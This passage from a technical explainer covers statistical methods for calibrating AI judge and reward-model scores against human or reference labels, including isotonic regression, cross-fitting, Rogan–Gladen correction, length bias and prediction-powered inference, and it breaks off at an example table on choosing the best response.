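Fitted values look more accurate than they are when the developer checks them against the same labels used to fit the curve. Cross-fitting avoids this by predicting each response's label with a curve fitted without that label. With 250 labels, the developer could divide the responses into five groups of 50, fit a curve to four groups, use it to predict the labels in the fifth, and do this once for each group. Responses to the same prompt should stay in the same group, since otherwise the label of one can influence the prediction for another.

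With only six labels, leaving out one at a time is practical. The values in the table are based on evenly spaced scores and linear interpolation between the fitted values.

| Label | Fitted value using all six | Prediction without this label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.400 − 0.200 = 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.575 |
| 0.8 | 0.750 | 0.550 |
| 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.800 |

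The first response forms a block of its own, so its fitted value is its label, 0.2. Fitting the curve to all six labels gives an average squared error of 0.004. Predicting each label from a curve fitted to the other five gives an error of 0.038, about nine times as large, which is a better estimate of the curve's error on new responses.

Cross-fitting also corrects the estimate of a policy's average label. Landesberg and Narayan average f(S) over all responses and then add the average cross-fitted residual:

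estimate = average of f(S) over all responses + average of (Y − f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾(S)) over the labelled ones,

where f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is a curve fitted without response i's group. With the ordinary fit the second term would be zero and correct nothing. In the six-label example it is −0.02. Landesberg and Narayan combined this correction with refitting the curve on resampled data, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the uncertainty of the curve but lacked the correction did so 70–89% of the time. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels in this test, in place of people.

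Leaving out one label at a time mainly makes the margin of error more reliable. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and 20 labels, van der Laan and van der Laan found that the 95% intervals from ordinary isotonic calibration contained the true value 81–87% of the time. The leave-one-out intervals were wider and contained it 90.5–92.5% of the time. But the method made the isotonic estimate itself more accurate in only one of 14 settings.

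### Other ways to fit the curve

The simplest alternative is linear rescaling, f(S) = a + bS, which requires estimating two numbers. It works well if the judge is too harsh or spreads its scores too widely by a constant factor, but it cannot correct a judge that separates bad responses clearly and bunches the good ones together. Linear rescaling can also predict ratings outside the scale, such as 10.4 out of 10, so van der Laan and van der Laan limit its predictions to the range of the observed labels.

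For yes-or-no labels, the usual two-number method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve:

f(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aS + b))).

Here S is a reward model's score, or the log-odds if the judge gives a probability. The predictions always lie between 0 and 1. Beta calibration adds a third parameter, so the correction near 0 can differ from the correction near 1. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) applies beta calibration to the combined verdicts of judge panels.

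Binning divides the scores into fixed ranges and averages the labels in each. It allows the average label to fall as the score rises, but the developer has to choose the bins. When Berta and colleagues compared binning with isotonic regression on a classification dataset, fixed bins began to overfit as they became finer, while isotonic regression stopped adding steps at about the point where error on new data was lowest. A monotone spline is a smooth non-decreasing curve that avoids abrupt steps, but the developer must decide how strongly to penalise bends.

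| Method | Assumed shape | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rescaling | Straight line | Nothing |
| Platt scaling | S-shaped curve | Nothing |
| Binning | Constant within each bin | Number and position of bins |
| Monotone spline | Smooth, never falls | Smoothness |
| Isotonic regression | Never falls | Nothing, or a minimum group size |

The choice between linear, spline and isotonic calibration made little difference to estimates of a policy's average label. In a simulation with 400 labels, van der Laan and van der Laan found typical errors of 0.0164 to 0.0166 for all three. They also estimated how often people preferred each of several models' responses, using 100 human labels per model. Compared with averaging the labels alone, linear rescaling reduced the variance by 3.1%, splines by 2.5% and isotonic regression by 2.4%. With 400 labels, the reductions were 2.8%, 2.7%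 and 2.6%.

Quantile matching estimates the distribution of human ratings rather than E[Y|S]. It gives a response at the 80th percentile of the judge's scores the human rating at the 80th percentile. *Quantiles, Not Points* compared 17 methods on five datasets of human ratings, and quantile matching ranked first overall, partly because it reproduced the spread of the ratings best. But to keep that spread, it shrinks the scores too little to predict individual labels well. In the earlier best-of-100 example, it would divide the winning score of 3.55 by 1.41 and predict 2.51, but the winner's label averages 1.77. It is therefore a poor choice for forecasting the quality of selected responses, though it may suit a developer who wants the overall distribution of ratings.

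How flexible the curve should be depends on the number of labels. With 50 labels, ten equal bins would hold five each. If ratings within each bin have a standard deviation of 1.5, the bin averages would have standard errors of 0.67, nearly half the difference between the lowest and highest averages in the opening case. A straight line is the sensible default here, or Platt scaling for yes-or-no labels. More flexible methods can fail badly with very few labels. In van der Laan and van der Laan's simulations with 20 labels, recalibration with a neural network gave up to 9.7 times the error of averaging the labels.

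With 250 labels, each of the ten bins would hold 25 and the standard errors would fall to 0.30. A monotone spline or isotonic regression with a minimum group size would then be reasonable. The developer can compare their cross-fitted errors with those of a straight line, and keep the line if neither curve does better.

With 5,000 labels the standard errors would be 0.07, small enough to reveal bends that a straight line would miss. Adding labels would not remove the error caused by the line's wrong shape, so isotonic regression and splines are then the better choices. Even fixed bins work well if each has enough labels. The developer may also have enough data to let the curve depend on other features, such as response length, or to drop the assumption that it never falls. Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage method does both by fitting a flexible spline, ranking the responses by its predictions,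 and applying isotonic regression to the ranks.

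## Which errors can calibration remove, and what must be assumed?

For responses like those in the calibration sample, a well-fitted curve removes all error from the average at each score, whatever the cause, including a judge's harshness, noise or preference for long answers. Using the curve for other responses requires assumptions about how the developer chose responses to label, the shape of the curve, and the policy that wrote the responses.

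### Choosing which responses to label

Suppose people in the opening case had rated only responses that users complained about, instead of a random sample. Human ratings might average 6.5 across all responses that scored 7, but 5 across those that drew complaints. The developer would then set f(7) to 5, and rating more responses that drew complaints would not correct the error.

The developer can label some responses with higher probability than others, as long as those probabilities are known. To study weak responses more closely, the developer might label 150 of the 900 responses that scored 5, 50 of those that scored 7, and 50 of those that scored 9. If the average rating at each score stays the same, the plain average of the 250 ratings falls to 6.0, because the sample includes too many weak responses. The calibrated average is still 6.53, because the ratings are a random sample at each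 score and the developer averages f(S) over all 5,000 responses.

If a response's chance of being labelled depends on something other than its score, such as its topic, the developer has to weight each label by the inverse of that chance. A medical answer with a 1 in 5 chance of being labelled gets a weight of 5, and a cooking answer with a 1 in 50 chance gets a weight of 50. Landesberg and Narayan also require every kind of response to have some chance of being labelled. If privacy rules prevent raters from seeing medical conversations, weighting the other labels cannot show how accurate the scores are for those conversations.

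The judge must also stay the same. If the supplier updates the underlying model or the developer rewrites the prompt, a score of 7 may mean something different.

### When the average label falls as the score rises

Isotonic regression assumes that the average human rating never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose a base policy produces poor, good and flattering answers in equal numbers. The judge scores them 5, 7 and 9, but people rate them 5, 7 and 6 on average. Isotonic regression pools the good and flattering answers and predicts 6.5 for both. Pooling preserves the overall average, so the estimate for the base policy is still correct at 6.0. But if a new policy produces only flattering answers that score 9, its estimate will be 6.5, although people would rate it 6.0 on average.

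Landesberg and Narayan treat the assumption as a way to stabilise the curve when labels are scarce. It helps somewhat even in this example, where the flattering answers have higher raw scores than the good ones but equal calibrated scores.

### The error for a new policy

A perfect curve for the base policy can still be wrong for another policy. The developer estimates the target policy's average label by its average calibrated score, E_π′[f(S, X)]. The true value is E_π′[Y]. Since the difference between two averages over the same responses is the average of the differences,

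E_π′[Y] − E_π′[f(S, X)] = E_π′[Y − f(S, X)].

The right-hand side is the target policy's average residual. The identity holds for any function f, so the calibrated average is correct exactly when transport holds.

To see whether more labels would help, we can split the residual in two. Let μ(S, X) be the base policy's average label at a given score and features, and μ′(S, X) the target policy's. Then

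E_π′[Y − f(S, X)] = E_π′[μ′(S, X) − μ(S, X)] + E_π′[μ(S, X) − f(S, X)].

The last term is the error in fitting the base policy's curve. It shrinks as the calibration sample grows if the method can fit the curve's true shape and the sample covers the scores that the target policy receives. The term before it is the difference between the two policies' average labels at the same score. Collecting more labels from the base policy cannot remove this difference, because those labels contain no information about it.

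The difference can arise even if both policies answer the same prompts, for example if the new policy answers in a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish this from distribution shift, in which the prompts change.

When a developer compares two policies, the error in the estimated gap between them is the difference between their average residuals. If the calibrated scores are 0.1 too high for both policies, the gap is still correct, but if they are too high for only one, the developer may pick the worse policy.

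### A judge that favours long answers

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and people rate it accurately. A judge scores short answers correctly but adds 0.2 to every long one. Length makes no difference to how well an answer serves people, and half of the base policy's answers are long. At a score of s, the average label is

E[Y|S = s] = s − 0.2 × (share of answers scoring s that are long).

Half of all answers are long, so calibration subtracts 0.1 on average. The table shows the results for three policies of equal quality if calibration subtracts about 0.1 at every score.

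| Policy | True quality | Raw score | Calibrated score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: half the answers long | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| All answers long | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| All answers short | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

For the base policy, the calibration overrates long answers by 0.1 and underrates short ones by 0.1, and these errors cancel. They do not cancel for the other two policies.

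The exact error is a little smaller than 0.1. Long answers are more common among the high scores, so the true curve subtracts more from high scores than from low ones. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the calibrated score is 0.08 too high for the policy that always writes long answers. The error approaches 0.1 as the spread of quality increases, because the score then predicts length less well.

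### Adding length to the calibration

The developer can fix this by including length as a feature, X. Labels of long answers are 0.2 below their scores, and labels of short answers match their scores, so the fitted function is

f(S, long) = S − 0.2 and f(S, short) = S.

All three policies then get 0.60. The method also works if length affects quality. Suppose long answers are 0.05 lower in quality because they waste readers' time. Their labels will be 0.25 below their scores, and the fit will subtract 0.25. The developer does not need to know in advance whether length matters, since the labels already reflect any effect it has.

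The calibration sample needs to include answers as long as those the target policy writes. If it contains only the base policy's answers, which run from 100 to 400 words, it cannot show how much the judge adds to the score of a 2,000-word answer.

Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage calibration is a general way to include such features. The first stage predicts the label with a smooth function of the score and the features, and the second uses isotonic regression to convert the ranks of those predictions into expected labels. The smooth function can give different predictions to a long and a short answer with the same score. It can also slope downwards where higher scores go with lower labels, as with the flattering answers above. The isotonic step makes the average calibrated score match the average label in the sample, whatever method the developer used in the first stage. It corrects the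 scale of the predictions but largely keeps their order. If the smooth function wrongly ranks long answers above short ones, isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring ranks where the labels conflict with that order.

Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment used labels from GPT-5 instead of people. Isotonic regression on the score alone put 91.8% of pairs of policies in the right order, and two-stage calibration with response length raised this to 94.4%. But the typical error in a policy's estimated average rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026. The two methods also differed in flexibility, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from using length. If GPT-5 also overrates long answers, the calibrated scores for those answers will be too high.

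This method cannot correct for a feature that nobody measures. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 for a confident tone instead of for length, and half of the base policy's answers sound confident. The arithmetic is the same, so the calibration overrates a policy that always sounds confident by about 0.1. A confident answer and a hesitant one with the same score have the same inputs to f, so f gives them the same prediction. The unmeasured feature does not bias the estimated average if it is equally common at each score under both policies, because f already includes its average effect.

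### Correcting for length without labels

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrects reward-model scores for length without human labels. The method assumes that each score is the response's true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length, and that true quality is unrelated to length on average. Any trend in the scores as responses get longer must then come from the bonus, so the method estimates that trend and subtracts it.

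To estimate the trend at a given length, the main method takes a fixed fraction of the scored responses, those closest to that length, and fits a straight line of score against length, giving the closest responses more weight. The line's value at that length is the estimate. The method then repeats the fit a few times with less weight on outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

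In the example above, long answers average 0.8 and short ones 0.6, so the method removes the 0.2 difference. But if long answers were really better by 0.1, the averages would differ by 0.3, and the method would remove that 0.1 along with the 0.2 bonus. Calibration with labels would remove only the bonus. The corrected scores may rank responses better, but they remain in the reward model's units, so the developer still needs labels to convert them into estimates of human ratings.

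Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The correction raised average accuracy by 2.93 percentage points. Applying it after a fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by 3.11 points, and no model lost more than about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

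Part of this gain probably reflects the benchmark. The shorter response is the better one 60% of the time on RewardBench, and 90% of the time on its hardest chat questions. Quality is therefore related to length on this benchmark, contrary to the method's assumption, and any method that reduces a reward model's preference for longer responses will tend to score better. Subtracting 1.4 times the estimated trend gave the highest accuracy, and this leaves the reward models with a preference for short responses. The paper suggests adjusting this multiplier when the developer knows that length matters, for example when prompts ask for concise answers.

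They also used the corrected scores to choose training examples for two chatbots, using two reward models for each. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbots' answers with those of a fixed reference model. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rate rose from 41–42% to 50–51% for Llama 3 8B, and from about 63% to about 70% for Gemma 2 9B. These win rates reflect GPT-4's judgements, and the adjustment favours methods that correct for length. A simple penalty per character achieved much of the improvement. With one of the reward models, it raised Llama's win rate from 41.0% to 48.4%, compared with 50.5% for the full correction.

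### Surrogates in medicine and economics

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they cannot wait to see how long patients live, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, and use it to predict a treatment's effect on survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. As Landesberg and Narayan apply it to AI evaluation, the human label must be independent of the policy given the score and the other features. For example, among responses that scored 7 and have the same other features, people's ratings must have the same distribution whichever policy wrote the responses.

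Transport is a weaker condition, because errors on long and short answers can cancel in the average. When they do, the developer can safely report the policy's average label. But if f overrates the long answers, using it to choose the policy's best answers would select too many long ones.

Economists often want to estimate a programme's long-term effects before they happen. The surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019, combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. For a job training scheme, it might predict earnings over ten years from employment and pay in the first year. The function f(S, X) similarly combines S and X into a prediction of the expected label. Economists often lack the long-term outcome for the people in the experiment, so they have to assume that the relationship found in other data still holds. A developer can usually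 test transport directly by labelling some of the target policy's responses.

A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome cannot replace these conditions. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively correlated with the outcome, but makes the outcome itself worse. The judge that favours long answers can produce this. If the base policy's quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89. Suppose a new policy always writes long answers and its true quality falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Its raw score rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and its calibrated score from 0.60 to 0.64, so a developer who trusted either score would choose the worse policy.

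The talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that a correlation between a surrogate and its target does not establish whether optimising the surrogate further will keep improving the target. It proposes studying whether improvements in the two continue to match.

### Which relationship stays the same?

Calibration assumes that the distribution of labels at each score, P(Y|S), or at least its mean, stays the same from one policy to the next. An older correction assumes instead that the distribution of scores among responses with a given label, P(S|Y), stays the same. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

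Suppose a judge marks answers as right or wrong. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a fraction θ of a policy's answers are right, the share that the judge passes is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

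θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

This is the correction that earlier recovered a true share of 90% from a pass rate of 74%, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to AI judges. The developer estimates q₁ from labelled answers that are right and q₀ from those that are wrong, so the labelled set need not contain the two groups in the same proportions as the target policy's output. The developer can therefore choose how to divide the labels between the groups, and the paper gives a method for doing so that makes the estimate more precise.

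Whether calibration or Rogan–Gladen is right depends on what changes. Suppose a judge errs on a random 20% of answers, and a base policy is right half the time. Then 80% of the answers the judge passes are right, as are 20% of those it fails, so f(pass) = 0.8 and f(fail) = 0.2. The table shows the estimates after two changes.

| What changes | True share right | Calibration | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
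| A new policy is right 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| The developer discards most answers that the judge fails | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.06 |

The better policy passes 74% of the time, so the calibrated estimate is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64. This is far too low because 97% of the responses the judge now passes are right, rather than 80%, and 69% of those it fails are right, rather than 20%. The judge's error rates have not changed, so Rogan–Gladen gives the correct answer.

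In the other case, the developer starts with 1,000 answers from the base policy and keeps the 500 that passed and a random 100 of the 500 that failed. Of the 600 kept answers, 420 are right, 400 that passed and 20 that failed. Calibration gives the correct 70%, as expected when the developer selects by score alone. But selection has changed the judge's error rates. The judge passed 95% of the right answers that were kept (400 of 420), while Rogan–Gladen still uses 80%, so it gives an estimate of 106% right.

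Calibration fails to transport to the better policy for the same reason as in the earlier example with normal noise, where a true improvement of 1 appeared as 0.5. If the noise is independent of quality, P(S|Y) is fixed. When the policy improves, good responses become more common at every score, so P(Y|S) must change. Calibration therefore fully removes uncorrelated noise from a policy's average only if the target policy has about the same distribution of quality as the base policy. Otherwise it pulls the estimate towards the base policy's average.

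A new model usually differs from the old one in quality and style, and a change of style can invalidate both methods. A judge that favours length passes a larger share of wrong answers when they are long, so its error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states that Rogan–Gladen remains valid across models if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right.

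The same paper warns that sharing error rates between models is especially risky when the judge is weak. The formula's denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake. Suppose half of a new policy's answers are right, and the judge's sensitivity for them is 0.05 higher than in the calibration sample. If q₁ and q₀ were both estimated at 0.8, J is 0.6 and the formula estimates that 0.54 of the answers are right. If both were estimated at 0.55, J is 0.1 and the estimate rises to 0.75.

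### A direct comparison of the two corrections

Landesberg and Narayan compared the methods on 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. Each method estimated how often the first response won. GPT-4o-mini gave each pair a continuous score, which calibration could use directly. Rogan–Gladen needed a yes-or-no verdict, so Landesberg and Narayan tried five cut-offs for the score and reported the best.

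When the calibration sample and the test set had the same proportion of wins, calibration was far more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Its typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061, and its 95% confidence intervals were nine times narrower. Both methods' intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. The judge's J averaged about 0.41, so Rogan–Gladen multiplied sampling errors by about 2.4. It also lost information by converting the scores into verdicts.

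They then varied the proportion of wins in the calibration sample and left the test set at about 51%.

| Wins in the calibration sample | Bias of calibration | Bias of Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.14 | Near zero |
| 70% | +0.14 | Near zero |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator's absolute bias averaged less than 0.007 across the shifts. When the calibration and test sets had the same share of wins, calibration still had the smaller typical error in this test, 0.009 against 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. But when the calibration sample had 30% wins and the true share in the test set was 21 percentage points higher, the calibrated estimate rose by only about 7 points.

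If the calibration and test sets have the same proportion of wins, a developer could ignore the judge, report the calibration sample's average and still be right. The test with matched samples therefore does not show whether calibration would detect a real difference between policies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* finds that correcting with residuals is often more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen correction for the same number of human labels.

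Landesberg and Narayan's experiment on computer programs shows the same pull towards the base policy's average. GPT-4o-mini estimated the chance that each program worked. Unit tests, rather than people, supplied the labels by running each program and checking its output. The base policy, GPT-4o, passed 87.4% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, 80.9% passed and the average residual was −0.065, so the calibrated estimate was about 87.4%, the same as for the base policy.

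Landesberg and Narayan attribute this error to GPT-4o-mini judging its own work. That may be part of it, but they also report a J of only 0.05 for code, which means the judge could barely distinguish working programs from broken ones. Calibrating such weak scores gives nearly every policy the base policy's average, whether or not the judge favours its own work. For a policy that wrote faulty programs on purpose, the calibrated estimate was about 84%, but only 56.0% of the programs passed.

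## How well does calibration work when the systems are fixed?

When the systems are fixed, a developer can use calibrated scores to estimate how good each system is on average, or to choose the best of several responses to a prompt. Calibration helps much more with estimating averages, because errors on individual responses partly cancel over thousands of prompts. A choice among four responses, however, depends on how the judge ranks those four.

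### Average quality on the Arena benchmark

For their main experiment, Landesberg and Narayan took 5,000 opening prompts from English conversations on Chatbot Arena and dropped 39 for technical reasons. Five policies answered the remaining 4,961. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor answers.

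GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored all of the roughly 25,000 responses, and GPT-5 supplied reference labels for all of them in place of people. Landesberg and Narayan could therefore fit a calibration to some of the base policy's labels and compare the resulting estimates with averages from the full set of labels. They varied the number of prompts and the share with labels, and repeated each setting 50 times. The table shows averages over all settings, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

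| Method | Typical error in a policy's average | Pairs of policies in the right order | Best policy identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.083 | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Calibrated on the score alone | 0.022 | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| Calibrated on score and length | 0.026 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

Landesberg and Narayan calculate that calibration cut the typical error by 72%. This figure excludes the unhelpful policy, whose calibrated score was 0.31 too high.

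Subtracting a constant might have achieved much of this. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample from the benchmark, with 480 labelled responses from the base policy. GPT-4.1-nano's scores averaged 0.840 and GPT-5's averaged 0.754. The 0.086 difference is about the size of the raw scores' typical error, which suggests that the raw estimates were wrong mainly because GPT-4.1-nano gives higher scores than GPT-5.

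Unsurprisingly, ranking improved less, because subtracting a constant never changes the order of the policies. Calibration on the score alone can reorder averages only where the calibration curve bends. In the opening case, a policy that always scores 7 has the same raw average as one that scores 5 and 9 equally often. Their calibrated averages are 6.5 and 6.25, because people value the step from 5 to 7 more than the step from 7 to 9.

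The unhelpful policy also inflates the ranking figures. Five policies form ten pairs, and four of those pairs include the unhelpful one. If every method ordered those four correctly, the success rates on the other six were about 85% for raw scores, 86% for calibrated scores and 91% with length added. These lower figures are more relevant to a developer choosing between serious candidates.

Accuracy was higher with more prompts. With about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5% of the base policy's responses, calibration put 98.7% of pairs in the right order. Scoring and labelling cost about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 label every response.

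Landesberg and Narayan also report that calibration reduced the typical error by 32–84% on the programming tasks described earlier, where unit tests supplied the labels. That range covers policies that met the transport condition, with labels for at least 10% of responses. But calibration gave nearly every policy the base policy's average, so the reduction would not extend to policies much better or worse than the base policy.

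### Reusing old responses

These estimates required new responses from each policy. A developer could try to avoid this by reweighting responses that the base policy has already written. Importance weighting gives each response a weight equal to its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the base policy, so a response counts for more if the target policy is more likely to write it than the base policy is.

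On the Arena benchmark, weighting the responses put 38% of pairs in the right order, and 47% after Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights, both worse than guessing. A response is a sequence of hundreds of word choices, and small differences in probability at each step multiply, so a few responses get nearly all the weight. For the policy with different instructions, the effective sample size was 0.6% of the nominal size, or about 30 prompts. The probabilities were also unreliable, since the effective sample size for the copy with a different seed should have been 100% of the nominal size but was 26%.

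Smoothing raised these percentages above 80%, but the rankings were still not useful because smoothing cannot add the kinds of response that the base policy rarely produces. Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating and scoring new responses, because these cost little compared with expert labels.

### Why the confidence intervals missed

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The intervals Landesberg and Narayan computed from raw scores contained it in none of 50. The standard error averaged 0.0039, so a typical interval extended 0.008 either side of an estimate that was off by 0.083. The standard error measures how much the average would change with a different sample of prompts. It does not include the judge's tendency to score too high, which is the same in every sample, so adding prompts narrows the interval around the wrong value.

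After calibration, the interval will still be too narrow if the developer treats the fitted curve as exact. In the opening case, the calibrated scores have a variance of about 0.3, so averaging 5,000 of them gives a standard error of √(0.3/5,000) = 0.008. But the curve is fitted to 250 human ratings. If these vary around the curve with a variance of 1.95, estimating it adds an error of about √(1.95/250) = 0.088. An interval based on the 0.008 alone would contain the true average about 14% of the time. On the Arena benchmark, intervals of this kind contained the true average 15–52% of the time.

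The augmented estimator, described earlier, adds the average cross-fitted residual to the average calibrated score. To get an interval, Landesberg and Narayan use a bootstrap:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping all responses to a prompt together.
2. Refit the calibration curve to the labelled responses in the draw.
3. Recompute the augmented estimate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and base the interval on the spread of the estimates.

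Each repetition uses its own calibration curve, so the spread includes uncertainty in the calibration. The intervals contained GPT-5's average 93–99% of the time across eight combinations of sample size and labelled share. They do not account for the possibility that the calibration fails to hold for other policies, because the residuals come from the base policy.

The two sources of error also determine how to divide a budget. With n scored and m labelled responses, the variance of the estimate is roughly

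A/n + B/m,

where A is the variance of the calibrated scores and B is the variance of the labels around them. If a score costs a and a label costs b, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

m/n = √(B/A) × √(a/b).

Landesberg and Narayan call their version of this a square-root law. In the opening case √(B/A) is 2.5, so if a human rating costs 1,000 times as much as an automatic score, the developer should collect about 8 ratings per 100 scores. In the Arena experiment, when 50 of 1,000 responses had labels, uncertainty in the calibration made up about 90% of the variance, so scoring more responses would have helped very little.

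### Prediction-powered inference

The augmented estimator is closely related to prediction-powered inference, a general way of combining many cheap predictions with a few true labels. Its basic form uses the raw scores:

estimate = average of S over all responses + average of (Y − S) over the labelled ones.

In the opening case, this gives 7.48 + (6.50 − 7.40) = 6.58. If the labelled responses are a random sample from the same policy, the estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, because the second term corrects for any offset in the first.

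Its precision does depend on the judge. In the opening case, the automatic scores vary more than people's ratings at the corresponding scores, and this extra variation goes into the residuals. If the ratings have a variance of 2.25, as before, the three estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The 250 human ratings alone | 6.50 | 0.095 |
| Prediction-powered, raw scores | 6.58 | 0.107 |
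| Prediction-powered, calibrated scores | 6.53 | 0.089 |

The developer would do better to ignore the judge than to use its raw scores, but using calibrated scores is modestly better than ignoring it. A later variant, PPI++, multiplies the raw scores by a fitted constant, here about 0.36. It matches the precision of the calibrated version almost exactly because the calibration curve is nearly straight.

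*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* analyses this approach and the Rogan–Gladen correction in a common framework. Chen and colleagues derive the estimator with the lowest large-sample variance possible under each approach's assumptions, and they give conditions under which the residual-based estimator is strictly more precise. Landesberg and Narayan report that Chen and colleagues also found that uncorrected intervals contained the true value 0% of the time when the judge was biased. Chen and colleagues' theory covers a single average, such as a win rate or a benchmark score, but not the reuse of one policy's calibration for another.

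### Tests with human labels

A cheap model may predict GPT-5 better than it predicts people, because language models learn from similar text and may share preferences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Why Inter-LLM Consensus Is Not Human Alignment". Tests with human labels are mostly smaller, and they measure different things.

In van der Laan and van der Laan's test, described earlier, calibration with 100 human labels for each model reduced the variance by 2–3%. This figure and Landesberg and Narayan's 72% have different baselines. Van der Laan and van der Laan compared calibration with the average of the human labels for the same model, which is already unbiased. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with raw scores for policies that had no labels of their own. Calibration can therefore correct a large offset in raw scores without labels for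 each policy, but it adds little when a developer already has those labels.

The human judgements in Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, come from votes on Chatbot Arena. The site turns users' votes into a rating for each model, similar to chess players' Elo ratings. A difference in ratings implies a win rate:

P(O beats R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

A 100-point lead in the human ratings, for example, implies a 64% win rate. Zhu and colleagues compared these win rates with those implied by five reward models' scores. Chatbots with higher human ratings generally got higher reward scores, but some scored far too high, notably Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained with preference optimisation.

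To correct this, they add a single offset, Δ, to all the overrated chatbot's scores, chosen so that its win rate against a reference chatbot matches the one implied by the votes. Suppose people prefer the chatbot 40% of the time, but the reward model gives it an 80% chance of winning every comparison. Reward models usually convert a difference in scores into a probability with an S-shaped curve, so the chatbot's score is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than the reference chatbot's. To match the votes, the difference should be log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so Δ is about −1.8.

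Zhu and colleagues applied the offset to pairs of responses to 20,000 instructions, recorded which response now scored higher, and retrained the reward model on those results. Across the five reward models, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, by 0.74 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for retraining on the same pairs without the offset. The model with the largest initial bias gained 1.6 points, while the one with the smallest lost 0.3. For the reward model they examined in detail, win rates also moved closer to those implied by human votes, including for two chatbots not used in the calibration.

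These results support using human data to correct an average, but they do not test a curve that maps scores to human ratings. The votes affect the calibration only through each chatbot's overall rating, and the same offset applies to all of that chatbot's responses, good or bad.

In *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) fit regressions that predict human feedback on individual responses from the judge's score and written explanation. Two responses that both scored 7 can therefore receive different predictions if the judge criticised only one of them. On four datasets, the regressions predicted human feedback better than the original judges did, on the measures the regressions were fitted to optimise. They were also competitive with specialised judges, a larger model and fine-tuning. Calibration may help small judges most, since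 *Quantiles, Not Points* reports that fitting scores to human ratings narrows the difference in error between small and large judges.

An AI judge can rank systems as a person does but score them further apart. This matters when a developer needs to know whether an improvement is large enough to be worth making. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studies source code that software has reconstructed from a compiled program. On 20 pairs, a judge and a human rater both nearly always preferred the version tidied by a language model over the raw reconstruction, but the average gap between the judge's scores was 2.8 times the gap between the human's. One rater and 20 pairs are little evidence, and the paper does not assume that the human was right.

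Very small samples may not be enough to estimate the benefit of calibration. When *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* fitted straight lines to human ratings, the 95% interval for the benefit included zero with fewer than about 40 labelled items. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends starting with a linear correction. In its tests on a scale from 1 to 5, a linear method did better overall with 100 reference labels, and a neural method did better with 1,500. Both kept the average within 0.08 of the reference, so the choice of method mattered little for estimating an average.

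### Choosing the best response

When a developer chooses among responses to one prompt, the judge needs to rank those responses correctly. A judge can fail at this and still correlate well with the reference labels across all prompts.

| Prompt | Response | Reference label | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | A | 3 | 5 |
| Hard | B | 5 | 4 |
| Easy | C | 8 | 9 |
| Easy | D | 9 | 8 |

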